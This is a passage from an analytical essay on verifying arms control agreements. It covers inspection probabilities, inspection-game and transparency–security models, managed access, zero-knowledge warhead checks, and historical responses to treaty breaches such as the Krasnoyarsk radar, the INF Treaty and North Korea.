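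An unused right to request an inspection might still deter a violation, because a government cannot be sure that nobody will use it. But 29 years without a known request must have weakened that deterrent. The weapons plant's neighbour could avoid this problem, and the need to accuse anyone, by agreeing in advance that certain readings, such as a large gap in the plant's plutonium accounts, automatically lead to an inspection.

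### Inspectors from the other side or from an international body

The choice of inspector may affect how easily a suspicion leads to a visit. In the Alva Myrdal Centre's 2026 comparison, Chennery and colleagues find that international bodies carry out 9 of the 13 kinds of challenge verification in the data, though they are responsible for only about a fifth of all mechanisms. Their inspectors tend to get access to wider areas, while inspectors from the other party look more closely at particular items, as the Americans did when they counted warheads on a Russian missile.

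Chennery and colleagues take the pattern for challenge inspections as a sign that an institution's credibility matters. They may be right, because an accused state would find it harder to dismiss an international body's finding as an enemy's invention. But international inspectors appear mostly in agreements with many parties, where states would find it difficult to all inspect one another. The data cannot separate these two explanations, and 13 cases are too few for much confidence. The data also describe rights on paper, including the right to request a chemical weapons challenge inspection, which no state is known to have used.

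Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that international bodies use remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate that inspectors from the parties do. This fits their workload, since the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. The neighbour has the strongest motive to inspect the weapons plant thoroughly, but also a motive to exaggerate what it finds. A mixed team would make it harder for either government to control the evidence.

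### How many visits are enough

Suppose a state has 70 sites, all equally likely to hide a violation, and inspectors visit 18 different ones at random each year. If one site is in violation, the chance of visiting it is 18/70, or about 26%. If three sites are, the chance of missing all of them is

(52/70) × (51/69) × (50/68) ≈ 0.40,

so the chance of finding at least one is about 60%. The table compares this with 28 visits to 70 sites, as under START I, and 18 visits to 35 sites, as under New START. It assumes that inspectors choose at random, never visit a site twice in the same year, and always recognise a violation when they see one.

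| Sites | Visits | Chance of finding one violating site | Chance if three sites violate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 18 | 26% | 60% |
| 70 | 28 | 40% | 79% |
| 35 | 18 | 51% | 90% |

When only one site is in violation, halving the number of sites raises the chance of finding it as much as doubling the number of visits. An agreement that makes a state concentrate its weapons in fewer places can therefore save many inspections. The chance of detection also grows over time. If the violation stays at one of the 70 sites and the inspectors draw a new sample of 18 each year, their chance of finding it within five years is about 77%, though the violator may need only one year.

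Inspectors can use evidence to choose which sites to visit. If satellite images narrowed the search to ten suspicious sites, and the violation was among them 80% of the time, visiting all ten would find it 80% of the time. The figures for random inspections also don't cover undeclared sites, because the random selection includes only declared ones.

Whether a given chance of discovery is enough depends on what the violator stands to gain and lose. Let p be the probability of detection, G the gain from a violation that goes unnoticed, and L the loss if inspectors detect it. A state that complies gets zero, while one that cheats can expect (1 − p)G − pL. Inspection therefore deters a state that weighs only these amounts if

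pL ≥ (1 − p)G, or equivalently p ≥ G/(G + L).

In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) derives essentially the same condition. With a detection probability of 18/70, the violator's loss if caught must be about 2.9 times the gain if undetected to deter a violation. If the loss and gain are equal, inspectors need a 50% chance of detection.

L is the net loss, after subtracting anything the violator keeps. The government with the weapons plant would gain 60 by running it past the deadline and has deposited 100 with a foreign bank. If inspectors catch it only after it has finished its material, it keeps the 60 and forfeits the 100, so L is 40 and the required probability of detection is 60%. If they catch it before it has gained anything, L is 100 and the required probability falls to 37.5%. Early detection can therefore make up for a smaller penalty.

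Avenhaus also models a plant that faces a thorough inspection at the end of each year, which detects any violation. Cheating becomes more profitable the longer it lasts. Without other visits, the penalty needed to deter cheating is at least the gain from a full year of it. One extra visit during the year halves that penalty if it never misses a violation. If the visit misses half of all violations, the penalty must still be two-thirds of the year's gain. These figures ignore false alarms, which weaken deterrence because they also harm a state that complies.

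### Why inspectors should announce the odds

Inspectors need to keep the time and place of a visit secret, but publishing the probabilities of visits can help them because they face a commitment problem of their own. If everyone complies, visits find nothing, and the inspectors are tempted to save money by skipping them. Avenhaus describes a Munich city treasurer who complained in 1997 that fines covered only about half the cost of ticket inspectors. But if the inspectors got every passenger to pay, they would collect no fines at all.

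Michael Maschler showed in the 1960s how a binding announcement could help an arms inspector. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) extends his result. A simple case of the model has two periods and one visit. The state gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 1 if caught. The inspector loses 1 from an undetected violation and 0.5 from a detected one. In this example, the inspector comes in the first period with a probability of one-third, and otherwise in the second.

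If the state cheats in the first period, it can expect 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. If it waits, it can also expect 1/3, because there is a one-third chance that the visit comes first and leaves the second period free for cheating. The state is therefore indifferent, and without a binding announcement, the inspector cannot rely on it to wait. If the inspector expected the state to comply in the first period, the inspector would save the visit for the second, and the state would then cheat in the first. In equilibrium, the state cheats in the first period two-thirds of the time, and the inspector expects to lose about 0.67.

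If the inspector instead commits to a draw that the state can check, and raises the chance of an early visit to just above one-third, waiting becomes the better choice for the state. The inspector still makes only one visit, but its expected loss falls to about 0.33. The state needs to know that the draw is genuine, but must not learn the result in advance.

The state in this model complies only while the inspector has a visit left, and cheats once it has seen the last one used. A yearly quota has the same weakness if inspectors use it up by October, unless satellites or other monitoring cover the rest of the year. Deciding by a separate lottery each month whether to inspect would avoid this, because an inspection in March would not rule out one in April. The number of visits and their total cost would then vary from year to year.

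### Seven inspections or three

The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over how many on-site inspections to allow when they negotiated a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect some of the doubtful sites. In 1960 they suggested 20 inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three, according to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*. The Soviet government withdrew its offer the following year, saying that the West wanted to send in spies.

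Nikita Khrushchev reopened the matter in a letter to President Kennedy on 19 December 1962, shortly after the Cuban missile crisis. He would now accept two or three inspections, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. In January he also agreed to move two automatic seismic stations to suit Kennedy. The Americans lowered their demand to ten inspections and then, in February 1963, to seven, but neither side moved further.

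Arithmetic could do little to settle how many inspections were needed, as an invented example shows. Suppose the instruments left 70 unexplained tremors a year, one of them a secret test, and inspectors had no reason to suspect one more than another. Three visits would find the test about 4% of the time, and seven visits 10%. If better instruments cut the number of unexplained tremors to ten, three visits would find it 30% of the time and seven visits 70%. The four extra visits would then matter much more, but a government might also feel safer accepting fewer visits.

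Experts disagreed about how well instruments could detect underground tests. The American government held that the Soviet Union could hide tests smaller than five kilotons. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* argued at the time that advances in seismology had made the American insistence on inspections look unwarranted. Even officials in Kennedy's administration disagreed about how many inspections they needed, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

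War on the Rocks concludes that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt each government should accept. Seismologists could estimate the chance of missing a small explosion, but they could not decide whether a 10% chance of detection was enough, or how much spying to accept in exchange for it. An American senator worried about missing a single test could accept the same estimate as a Soviet general worried about spying and still want a different number.

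The negotiators avoided the dispute by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. This removed the need for on-site inspections, and they reached agreement after 12 days of talks in Moscow, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The United States and the Soviet Union went on testing underground for more than 25 years.

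## How inspection exposes secrets, and ways to limit it

Khrushchev's government feared that American inspectors would spy, and inspectors later did. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* notes that both superpowers routinely put intelligence staff on their inspection teams, and that each quietly accepted this from the other. An inspector who comes to confirm that a weapons plant has closed may also see the air defences along the road and the weak points in the plant's fence. The inspector's government could use this information in an attack. Access that proves compliance may therefore also help the other side, a problem known as the transparency–security trade-off.

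### How much openness a deal needs and how much is safe

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model two states that divide something worth 1 in each period. One can try to arm in secret while the other watches. An attempt costs k per period and succeeds with probability λ, in which case everyone learns of it at once. If it fails, the watching state detects it with probability τ. A payoff in the next period is worth δ times the same payoff now. Under an agreement, the watching state offers the other a better share for not arming, and withdraws the offer if it discovers an attempt.

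Such an agreement can deter secret arming if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V).

W is what the arming state could expect from a conflict once it has its new weapons, and V is what it would get if the other state caught and punished it. S is the total the two states save by keeping the agreement instead of falling back on punishment. It is also the largest reward the watching state can offer without preferring to end the deal. The left side is the expected loss of that reward, and the right side is the expected gain from an attempt minus its cost.

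With δ = 0.9, λ = 0.1, k = 0.2 and S = 1, the condition becomes 0.09 + 0.81τ ≥ −0.2 + 0.09(W − V). If the advantage W − V is 4, τ must be at least 9%; if it is 8, at least 53%. A state whose satellites detect 20% of attempts could rely on them in the first case but would need inspectors in the second. Coe and Vaynman likewise expect a limit of 100 nuclear weapons to need less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons would matter less.

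The model assumes that arming usually takes many periods. If an attempt were certain to succeed in one period, λ would be 1, τ would drop out of the formula, and inspection would make no difference. The model is therefore less useful for analysing a plant that is days away from finishing the material for its first weapon.

Openness also changes what the watching state could gain by breaking the deal. Let M be its value from a conflict in which it can use what its inspectors have learned. The arming state, for its part, could shut the inspectors out and try to arm openly. Let C be what it would get if that attempt failed. The states can find a division that keeps both in the agreement only if

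1 + δM − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)C] ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

The right side is the total value available, which is 10 when δ is 0.9. If W is 9 and C is 1, M can be at most 8.42. Because M rises as inspectors see more, this limit on M also limits how much the arming state can safely let them see.

Suppose that satellites alone detect 20% of attempts, and that a conflict would be worth 8 to the watching state and 1 to the other. Inspectors can raise the detection rate, but each extra ten percentage points shifts some of the conflict's value to the watching state. The table applies both conditions to three sizes of shift.

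| Value shifted per extra 10 points | Detection needed | Highest safe detection | Agreement possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 55% | 100% | Yes |
| 0.10 | 57% | 62% | Yes, narrowly |
| 0.20 | 63% | 41% | No |

In the last row, no level of openness satisfies both states. The required detection rate also rises down the table, because a watching state that would do better in a conflict demands a larger share of the deal, which leaves less to reward the other state for complying. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed nothing useful, some level of monitoring would always support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

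### Iraq and the inspectors

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and tied the lifting of sanctions to compliance. According to the Arms Control Association, the burden of proof was on Iraq, which had to declare everything and accept whatever checks the inspectors considered necessary. Inspectors from the IAEA and a new UN Special Commission, UNSCOM, eliminated most of Iraq's prohibited capabilities without its full cooperation, according to the Arms Control Association's *Disarming Iraq*.

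Iraq concealed most of its biological weapons programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995. Inspectors therefore wanted to see places where Iraq might still be hiding something, including presidential palaces and the Special Security Office. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the office guarded him as well as concealing the weapons programmes. Meanwhile, the United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman report that the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

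Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind. In recordings captured after the 2003 invasion, Saddam and his officials discuss whether accepting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but senior American officials took its resistance as a sign that it still had something to hide.

Refusing an inspection is weak evidence that a government has banned weapons when an innocent government would also have reason to refuse. Suppose a government with banned weapons would refuse 90% of the time, and one that has none but fears a coup would refuse 60% of the time. A refusal should then raise outsiders' estimate that the government has banned weapons only from, say, 50% to 60%.

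Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted inspections and the war would not have happened. This conclusion goes further than their evidence, because Saddam's government also came to believe that sanctions would continue whatever it did, and in 1998 the US Congress made his removal official policy. If compliance brings no reward, even harmless inspections are not worth accepting. Fear of spying explains well which sites Iraq kept closed to inspectors, but it may not explain why the two governments never reached a settlement.

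### Battleships, aircraft and missiles

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their largest warships but could not agree on limits for armies or air forces. The Washington treaty of 1922 and the London treaty of 1930 had no inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in full view, so spies and newspapers could follow its progress. The British Admiralty thought the number of ships and the size of their guns could be checked without inspection. Small excesses in tonnage might escape notice, but the Admiralty thought these mattered little.

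Aircraft were harder to limit because factories could switch quickly from civilian planes to bombers. Countries with conscription could also expand their armies quickly. Inspection was possible in principle, since the Allies had supervised German disarmament after the First World War. France insisted on it for any new limits, but Britain refused. The Admiralty warned that inspectors would find some of its war stocks dangerously low. France might then have concluded that Britain could not honour its 1925 promise to help defend it against Germany, so Britain had as much reason to hide the shortage from France as from an enemy.

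Coe and Vaynman mention that the powers could have avoided this problem by banning all motor vehicles, which would have slowed mobilisation and been easier to check. The cost to their economies would have been enormous.

Coe and Vaynman's Cold War cases begin with a 1964 American proposal to freeze the numbers of missiles and bombers. The United States asked for extensive inspections, and the Soviet Union refused. American officials privately disliked the idea of Soviet inspectors in American factories. SALT I succeeded in 1972 without inspectors, which Coe and Vaynman attribute to better satellites.

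Other explanations are possible. American satellites were already photographing the Soviet Union in 1960. A freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union far behind in numbers, as Coe and Vaynman acknowledge, but by 1972 it had largely caught up. Both countries had also moved their military missiles from open launch pads into silos, which made them easier to tell apart from space rockets. Better satellites probably helped, but we cannot isolate their effect from these other changes by comparing only two negotiations.

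In the first INF talks, which broke down in 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and any place. American officials later realised what this would let the Soviet Union see and nicknamed the idea "Fruit Loops", because Soviet inspectors could have demanded to visit a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA recommended dropping on-site inspections altogether. In the second round, from 1985, the United States proposed intrusive inspections but access to only one production plant. It also developed the X-ray scanner later used at Votkinsk, which revealed little about the permitted missiles.

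Soviet leaders changed their minds too. At an August 1986 Politburo meeting on conventional forces, the chief of the general staff warned that inspectors would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions were. The political leaders overruled him. They had decided that the military was mainly hiding its own failings, and that exposing these would hardly affect the balance of power.

Coe and Vaynman treat this as a new assessment of the risk, but Gorbachev already wanted to cut military spending, and leaders who want an agreement have reason to play down its risks. The timing of the final talks is better evidence, because the two sides had already settled which missiles to eliminate but kept arguing about inspection until less than a month before they signed.

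### Technologies that are hard to inspect

How severe the trade-off is depends partly on the technology. If a weapon looks like a civilian product, inspectors need closer access to tell them apart. If armed forces and industry use the technology widely, that access is more likely to expose other secrets. The table gives examples of the four combinations.

| | Easy to tell from civilian uses | Hard to tell from civilian uses |
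|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: agreements with or without inspections | Nuclear material: intrusive inspections of a few kinds of plant |
| **Many uses** | Warships, tanks and aircraft: remote monitoring or restricted inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, modern satellites and biotechnology: almost no agreements |

Most states accept nuclear inspections partly because a power reactor reveals little about an army or navy. In talks on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, by contrast, the Soviet Union wanted to include the American Space Shuttle. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also damage it. The United States denied that the shuttle was a weapon but struggled to find a way to prove that it wasn't. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a complete ban on anti-satellite weapons, and that the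 necessary inspections might expose sensitive information.

These categories are broad, and a technology can move between them. Satellites, for example, had few uses in 1960 and many by 1980. States may also leave a weapon unrestricted because they want it, whether or not they could verify a ban.

### The failed protocol on biological weapons

Biotechnology combines both difficulties. A fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, and a laboratory can regrow a destroyed stock from a small vial. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors.

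In 1995 the convention's members began negotiating a verification protocol. By 2001 the chairman had drafted one that required declarations from certain laboratories and plants, visits to some of them, and investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected it that July. The American negotiator argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would put defence and business secrets at risk. In the terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, he was claiming that the visits would reveal too little to prove compliance but still enough to threaten security.

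An earlier decision supports this explanation. According to a history of the Soviet programme cited by Coe and Vaynman, the United States opposed stronger monitoring in 1991 primarily to protect its own biodefence work. It gave up a chance to inspect the state it suspected most, even though it had just discovered how large the Soviet programme was.

But there are at least three rival explanations. The first is that no practical inspection could have verified the convention, in which case secrecy was a secondary issue. The second is pressure from American drug companies, which worried about their trade secrets. The third is that George W. Bush's new administration was generally hostile to multilateral agreements. It also rejected the Kyoto Protocol on climate change that year.

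Commercial secrecy alone is a poor explanation for the draft's failure, because Britain and Germany had large drug industries and were willing to continue with it. The chemical industry had also accepted inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention after helping to design them. The change of president from Bill Clinton to George W. Bush probably mattered, since Clinton had publicly supported a protocol. But the 1991 decision came before either took office, so the concern about biodefence was not simply an excuse invented in 2001. The draft most likely failed because the Bush administration disliked such treaties, and this one offered weak detection while putting real secrets at risk.

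Members returned to the question in 2022, when they created a working group to consider ways to strengthen the convention, including verification. They asked it to finish by the end of 2025 if possible. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. Such a system might analyse data faster, but someone would still have to collect the data from laboratories that want to protect their work.

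The convention still had no inspectorate in September 2026, when the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) said it faced a defining test. That month, *UNIDIR advances dialogue on science and technology for the Biological Weapons Convention* (Lopez Conte, 2026) reported on discussions of scientific advice and practical tools. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) argues that new measures must also cover threats to agriculture and risks that AI makes possible. Widening the scope in this way would bring in more kinds of laboratory and increase the number of secrets to protect.

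### Managed access

Managed access means inspection under agreed limits that protect unrelated secrets. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state facing a challenge inspection may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals. It may let inspectors enter only some rooms, provided the inspectors choose those rooms at random. If it withholds access, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is not hiding a violation.

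Suppose a building has 100 rooms, five of which contain banned equipment. Inspectors who choose 20 rooms at random have about a 68% chance of finding banned equipment, while the host keeps 80 rooms private. If the host can fit all the equipment into one room, the chance falls to 20%. Random selection also works only if nobody can move the equipment after the inspectors choose.

Even a well-managed visit reveals the size of a site, its layout and which objects the host wants to cover. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* mentions that a visitor might carry away useful dust on their shoes. Some leaks are unavoidable because the information that proves compliance is the secret. Inspectors who check that a base has no banned missiles must know where the base is, and their government can later target it.

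International inspectors might report only whether the state has complied and keep whatever else they learn confidential. This requires both governments to trust them, and UNSCOM showed that a national intelligence service can infiltrate an international team. A more reliable precaution is for the owner of the weapons plant to move its unrelated military work elsewhere before the first inspection, although the neighbour would want proof that no plutonium left with it.

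In 1959 the Soviet Union proposed to widen inspectors' access in stages as disarmament progressed. This would protect a state's secrets while it still had weapons worth spying on. But inspectors need to check the baseline at the beginning, when the state has the most to hide.

### Instruments that show only a result

A treaty that limits nuclear warheads may require inspectors to confirm that an object is a real warhead before its owner dismantles it, since the owner could otherwise dismantle fakes. But a detailed measurement of a warhead's radiation could expose its design. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) describe the problem as proving that an object is a nuclear weapon without revealing anything else.

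The traditional solution is an information barrier, a set of technical and procedural protections around a measuring device. The device measures the warhead and compares the result with an agreed standard. Inspectors see only a pass or a fail, for instance a green or red light, and never the underlying data.

The inspectors worry that the host has rigged the device to pass a fake warhead, while the host worries that it secretly stores or transmits the measurements. Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2012), in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, note that the host will want to certify the equipment before agreeing to use it. The inspectors could pick one of several identical devices at random for the measurement and take another home to examine. But the host will not let them take home the one that measured its warhead, because it may still hold the data.

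Even a pass-or-fail test can reveal a secret if inspectors can keep changing the question. Suppose they know that a warhead contains between 0 and 10 kg of plutonium and can ask whether the amount exceeds any figure they choose. By asking about the midpoint each time, they could narrow the range to about 10 grams in ten questions. The parties therefore have to fix the standard in advance. But if the standard is too loose, an ordinary lump of plutonium might pass as a warhead.

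### Comparing warheads without measuring them

A zero-knowledge check never collects the secret data. Suppose a host has two cups with the same number of marbles and wants to prove this without revealing the number. The host secretly subtracts that number from 100 and puts the resulting number of marbles in each of two buckets. The inspector chooses which cup to empty into which bucket, then finds 100 marbles in each. She now knows that the cups matched, but not how many marbles they held.

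If the cups held different numbers, the host could prepare a different bucket to match each one. But it has to prepare them before the inspector chooses which bucket goes with which cup, and she will mismatch them half the time. After five rounds with fresh buckets, the host would have only about a 3% chance of escaping detection.

In 2016 Glaser, Goldston, Sébastien Philippe and Francesco d'Errico tested this idea with neutrons. Physics World reports that they used 5 cm cubes of steel and aluminium in place of warheads. An object blocks some of the neutrons fired at it, and detectors behind it record its shadow. The detectors contained droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons strike them, and had no electronics for either side to tamper with.

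The researchers first recorded the shadow of a reference object. They then preloaded each of seven detectors with enough bubbles to make up for the neutrons it would block. If the inspected object matched, every detector should finish with about 1,200 bubbles, the same as if nothing had stood in the beam. The inspector would see a flat pattern with random noise and learn nothing about the object's shape.

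The matching object's pattern was well within the expected noise, since a genuine object would deviate at least that much 47% of the time. The researchers also tested four fakes, made by swapping the pattern from left to right, adding a steel cube, removing one, and replacing one with aluminium. The first three produced deviations that would almost never occur by chance. For the aluminium cube, the probability was 1.3%, so inspectors who accepted a 5% rate of false alarms would have rejected the fake, but those who accepted only 1% would have let it pass. Longer exposures would help, since four times as many neutrons would halve the noise relative to the count.

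In a real check, the inspector would assign the preloaded detectors at random, as with the buckets. If one of ten objects were a fake with its own matching detectors, the inspector would have a one-in-ten chance of pairing them. If a wrong pairing also escaped notice 10% of the time, the host's cheating would go undetected 19% of the time. Three independent rounds would reduce this to under 1%. Proposals for confidential checks on AI chips similarly aim to prove a claim without exposing the data behind it.

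Secrets stay protected only if the host is honest and careful. A fake leaves a visible pattern that reveals part of how it differs from the reference, which may discourage cheating. But if the host places a genuine warhead at the wrong angle, the pattern could reveal part of the warhead's design. The host must also be sure that inspectors can do nothing with the detectors except count the bubbles.

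The experiment used simple objects, one viewing angle and one neutron energy. Princeton University (2016) listed unsolved problems, including how to maintain trust in the preloaded detectors and how to use neutron beams safely on real warheads. The hardest problem may be ensuring that the reference warhead is real, because if it is a fake, identical fakes will pass every test. Inspectors could choose the reference from a missile in service, since a state is unlikely to arm its missiles with dummies, but they would then have to guard it until the comparison. The method can also test only the warheads that the host presents.

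## Deciding that a breach has occurred, and responding

Proof of a breach achieves little unless a response follows. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought that negotiators neglected this problem. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960), he argued that the risk of detection will not deter a government unless it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. In *After Detection* (Iklé, 1961), he considered what the injured country could do next. A violator may be able to discourage a response, get around it or absorb it. Negotiators therefore need to study how the other side would avoid penalties as well as detection.

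The condition for deterrence by inspection can include this. Suppose inspectors detect a violation with probability p, and the other parties then respond with probability r. Cheating does not pay if

pr ≥ G/(G + L),

where G is the gain from a violation that brings no response and L is the loss from one that does. If G and L are equal, the right-hand side is 50%. Inspectors who detect 90% of violations would seem to have plenty to spare. But if the other parties respond only half the time, pr is 45% and cheating pays. Even perfect detection would raise it only to 50%.

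### Restoring the balance or punishing

Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people soon forget. He thought economic and political penalties might restrain a cautious government but not an adventurous one, and he doubted they would work without military measures behind them.

He divided military responses into two kinds. A restorative response recreates the situation that would have existed without the agreement. For example, the weapons plant's neighbour could send its troops back to the border. A punitive response leaves the violator worse off than if it had never signed, as when the neighbour doubles its garrison.

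Restoration alone deters poorly, because a cheater gains if the violation escapes notice and otherwise only returns to where it would have been without a deal. Iklé described the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Suppose undetected cheating is worth 60 to the cheater and the agreement is worth 5. Under restoration, a caught cheater loses only those 5, so pr has to reach 92% to deter cheating. A punishment that raises the loss to 60 lowers the required pr to 50%.

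Sometimes the injured country cannot restore the balance by matching the violation. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, and it would not have rebuilt its arsenal to answer a Russian violation. Iklé wrote that a country that punishes a violation must also be ready to spend more on defence and to risk a faster arms race. A violator may reasonably doubt that a democracy will do either when the evidence is a disputed photograph.

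### Roberts's reassessment

Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, asked whether this pessimism still held forty years later. Much had improved. The United States had joined more than 30 arms control agreements, many with their own bodies for handling disputes. The five permanent members of the Security Council all belonged to the main treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and in 1992 they had declared the spread of such weapons a threat to peace.

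Roberts found few cases in which anyone had brought a violator back into compliance, apart from those where the regime changed, as in Russia. One reason he gives, which Iklé had not foreseen, is that a violation of a treaty with many parties threatens some of them much more than others. For example, Middle Eastern states took little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian states took little in Iraq's weapons.

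The other reason is that evidence may not persuade. Iklé had wanted proof that the public would see as authoritative and impartial. But in the 1980s the Reagan administration failed to persuade its allies that the Soviet Union and its partners were using toxic "yellow rain" in Asia. The Clinton administration later struggled to show that a Sudanese medicine factory it had bombed had been making weapons. Roberts adds that governments may find it more convenient to dispute American evidence than to act on it.

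Allies had good reason to be cautious. Roberts treated Iraqi violations as an established fact, but Iraq turned out to have already suspended its weapons programmes. North Korea, his other test case, exploded a nuclear device five years after he wrote.

### Who judges a breach

Under the first American–Soviet agreements, only the two governments decided whether a breach had occurred. The ABM Treaty of 1972 created a Standing Consultative Commission, in which officials from both sides met in private at least twice a year. It had no referee, no vote and no standard of evidence. Each side presented what it was willing to reveal, and the commission could decide something only if both agreed. The INF Treaty's Special Verification Commission worked in much the same way.

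Such talks could settle small disputes. In the 1970s, after Soviet complaints, the United States reduced the size of the covers it placed over missile silos. Serious accusations were harder to settle, because the accused government had to agree to any finding against it. Roberts recounts that one American defence secretary called the commission "a diplomatic carpet under which Soviet violations have been continuously swept".

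In the nuclear safeguards system, the 35 states on the IAEA's Board of Governors decide whether a country is in non-compliance. Inspectors report to the director general, who reports to the Board. The Board decides by a simple majority of the states voting. Abstentions do not count, so when eight states abstained and 26 voted on Iran in September 2026, 14 votes would have been enough. Under the standard safeguards agreement, the Board can act without proof that a state has diverted material for a weapon if the agency is unable to verify that none has been diverted.

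The agency's statute tells the Board to report non-compliance to the Security Council but sets no date for doing so. In practice, the Board may vote on the finding and the referral separately. According to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, the Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 and referred that breach to the Council in a separate resolution almost 15 months later. The Council needs nine of its 15 votes to impose sanctions, and any of the five permanent members can veto them.

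The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons separates investigation from judgement more clearly. Since a contested vote in 2018, some of its investigators have been able to name those responsible for an attack. They need "reasonable grounds to believe" that a party was responsible, a lower standard than a criminal court uses. The members then decide what follows. The 41-member executive council needs 28 votes for a decision of substance, so 14 states can block one by abstaining. The conference of all members needs only two-thirds of those voting, and it suspended Syria's voting rights this way in 2021. It can recommend collective measures against a violator but refers the most serious cases to the Security Council, where the veto applies again.

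| Who judges | Votes needed | Evidence needed | Where a case can stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-party commission | Agreement of both governments | No set standard | The accused refuses to agree |
| IAEA Board | Majority of states voting | The agency cannot verify that no material is missing | No date for a finding or referral; Security Council veto |
| Chemical weapons organisation | 28 of 41 on the council, or two-thirds of those voting at the conference | Reasonable grounds to believe, for naming a culprit | Access for investigators; abstentions on the council; Security Council veto |

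### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

In July 1983, American satellite photographs revealed a huge unfinished radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, because a radar in the interior could help guide a missile defence. This one stood hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced northeast across Siberia.

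The United States raised the matter in the Standing Consultative Commission that autumn. Soviet officials replied that the radar would track satellites, which the treaty allowed. Photographs clearly showed where the radar stood but could not establish its purpose. In January 1984 President Reagan told Congress that the radar was "almost certainly" a violation, and in February 1985 he called it a violation without that qualification.

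Little followed at first. Some members of the administration wanted to leave the treaty, but the president did not. Senator Malcolm Wallop complained that those debating Soviet violations quibbled about legal trivia and ignored the state of American defences.

In September 1987 the Soviet government let three members of Congress visit the site, and halted construction the next month. It also tried to trade the radar for concessions over American radars in Greenland and Britain, which it called violations too. In August 1988 the United States said it would sign no new treaty on long-range weapons while the radar stood. In autumn 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, promised to dismantle the radar without conditions, then admitted to the Soviet parliament that the radar broke the treaty.

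The slow response did little harm because American satellites had found the radar when it was still years from completion, and it never came into operation, so the Soviet Union gained nothing from it. Mikhail Gorbachev also wanted the new treaty, so the American refusal put pressure on him. The same refusal might have achieved nothing with a leader who had no interest in further agreements.

### The missile that ended the INF Treaty

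The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, but its inspections ended in 2001. Later that decade, according to American intelligence, Russia began testing a new cruise missile, the 9M729. It first flew the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, a test the treaty allowed for some missiles not based on land, and then flew it over shorter distances from a mobile launcher. Neither test looked like a clear violation, but together they allowed Russia to develop a mobile missile with a prohibited range.

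American officials raised the matter with Russia in May 2013 and publicly accused it of a violation in July 2014. They did not name the missile publicly until late 2017, partly to protect their intelligence sources. Russia could therefore say it did not know which missile they meant. Once the Americans named it, Russia admitted that the missile existed but said its range was under 500 kilometres.

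The Special Verification Commission met in 2016, for the first time in 13 years, and again in 2017, without result. By early 2017 Russia had begun deploying the missile. The United States restricted exports to two Russian companies that December. A year later NATO's foreign ministers endorsed the accusation, and the United States gave Russia 60 days to comply. Russia showed foreign officers a launcher and a missile container in January 2019, but a stationary display could not prove the missile's range. The United States suspended its obligations in February, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

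Sixteen days later, the United States tested its own ground-launched cruise missile. This was restoration in Iklé's sense, because it returned both countries to the position they would have held without a treaty. Russia kept its missiles and was several years ahead. It also accused the United States of violations, in particular of installing launchers in Romania that could fire cruise missiles. The treaty provided no independent body to rule on either country's claims.

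### North Korea from 1992 to 2006

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. The government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. That summer, laboratory analysis of the inspectors' samples suggested that it had separated plutonium several times. American satellite images showed two sites that appeared to hold undeclared waste.

The IAEA asked to inspect both sites in February 1993. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board found it in non-compliance and referred it to the Security Council by 28 votes to two, with China and Libya opposed. The Council asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect.

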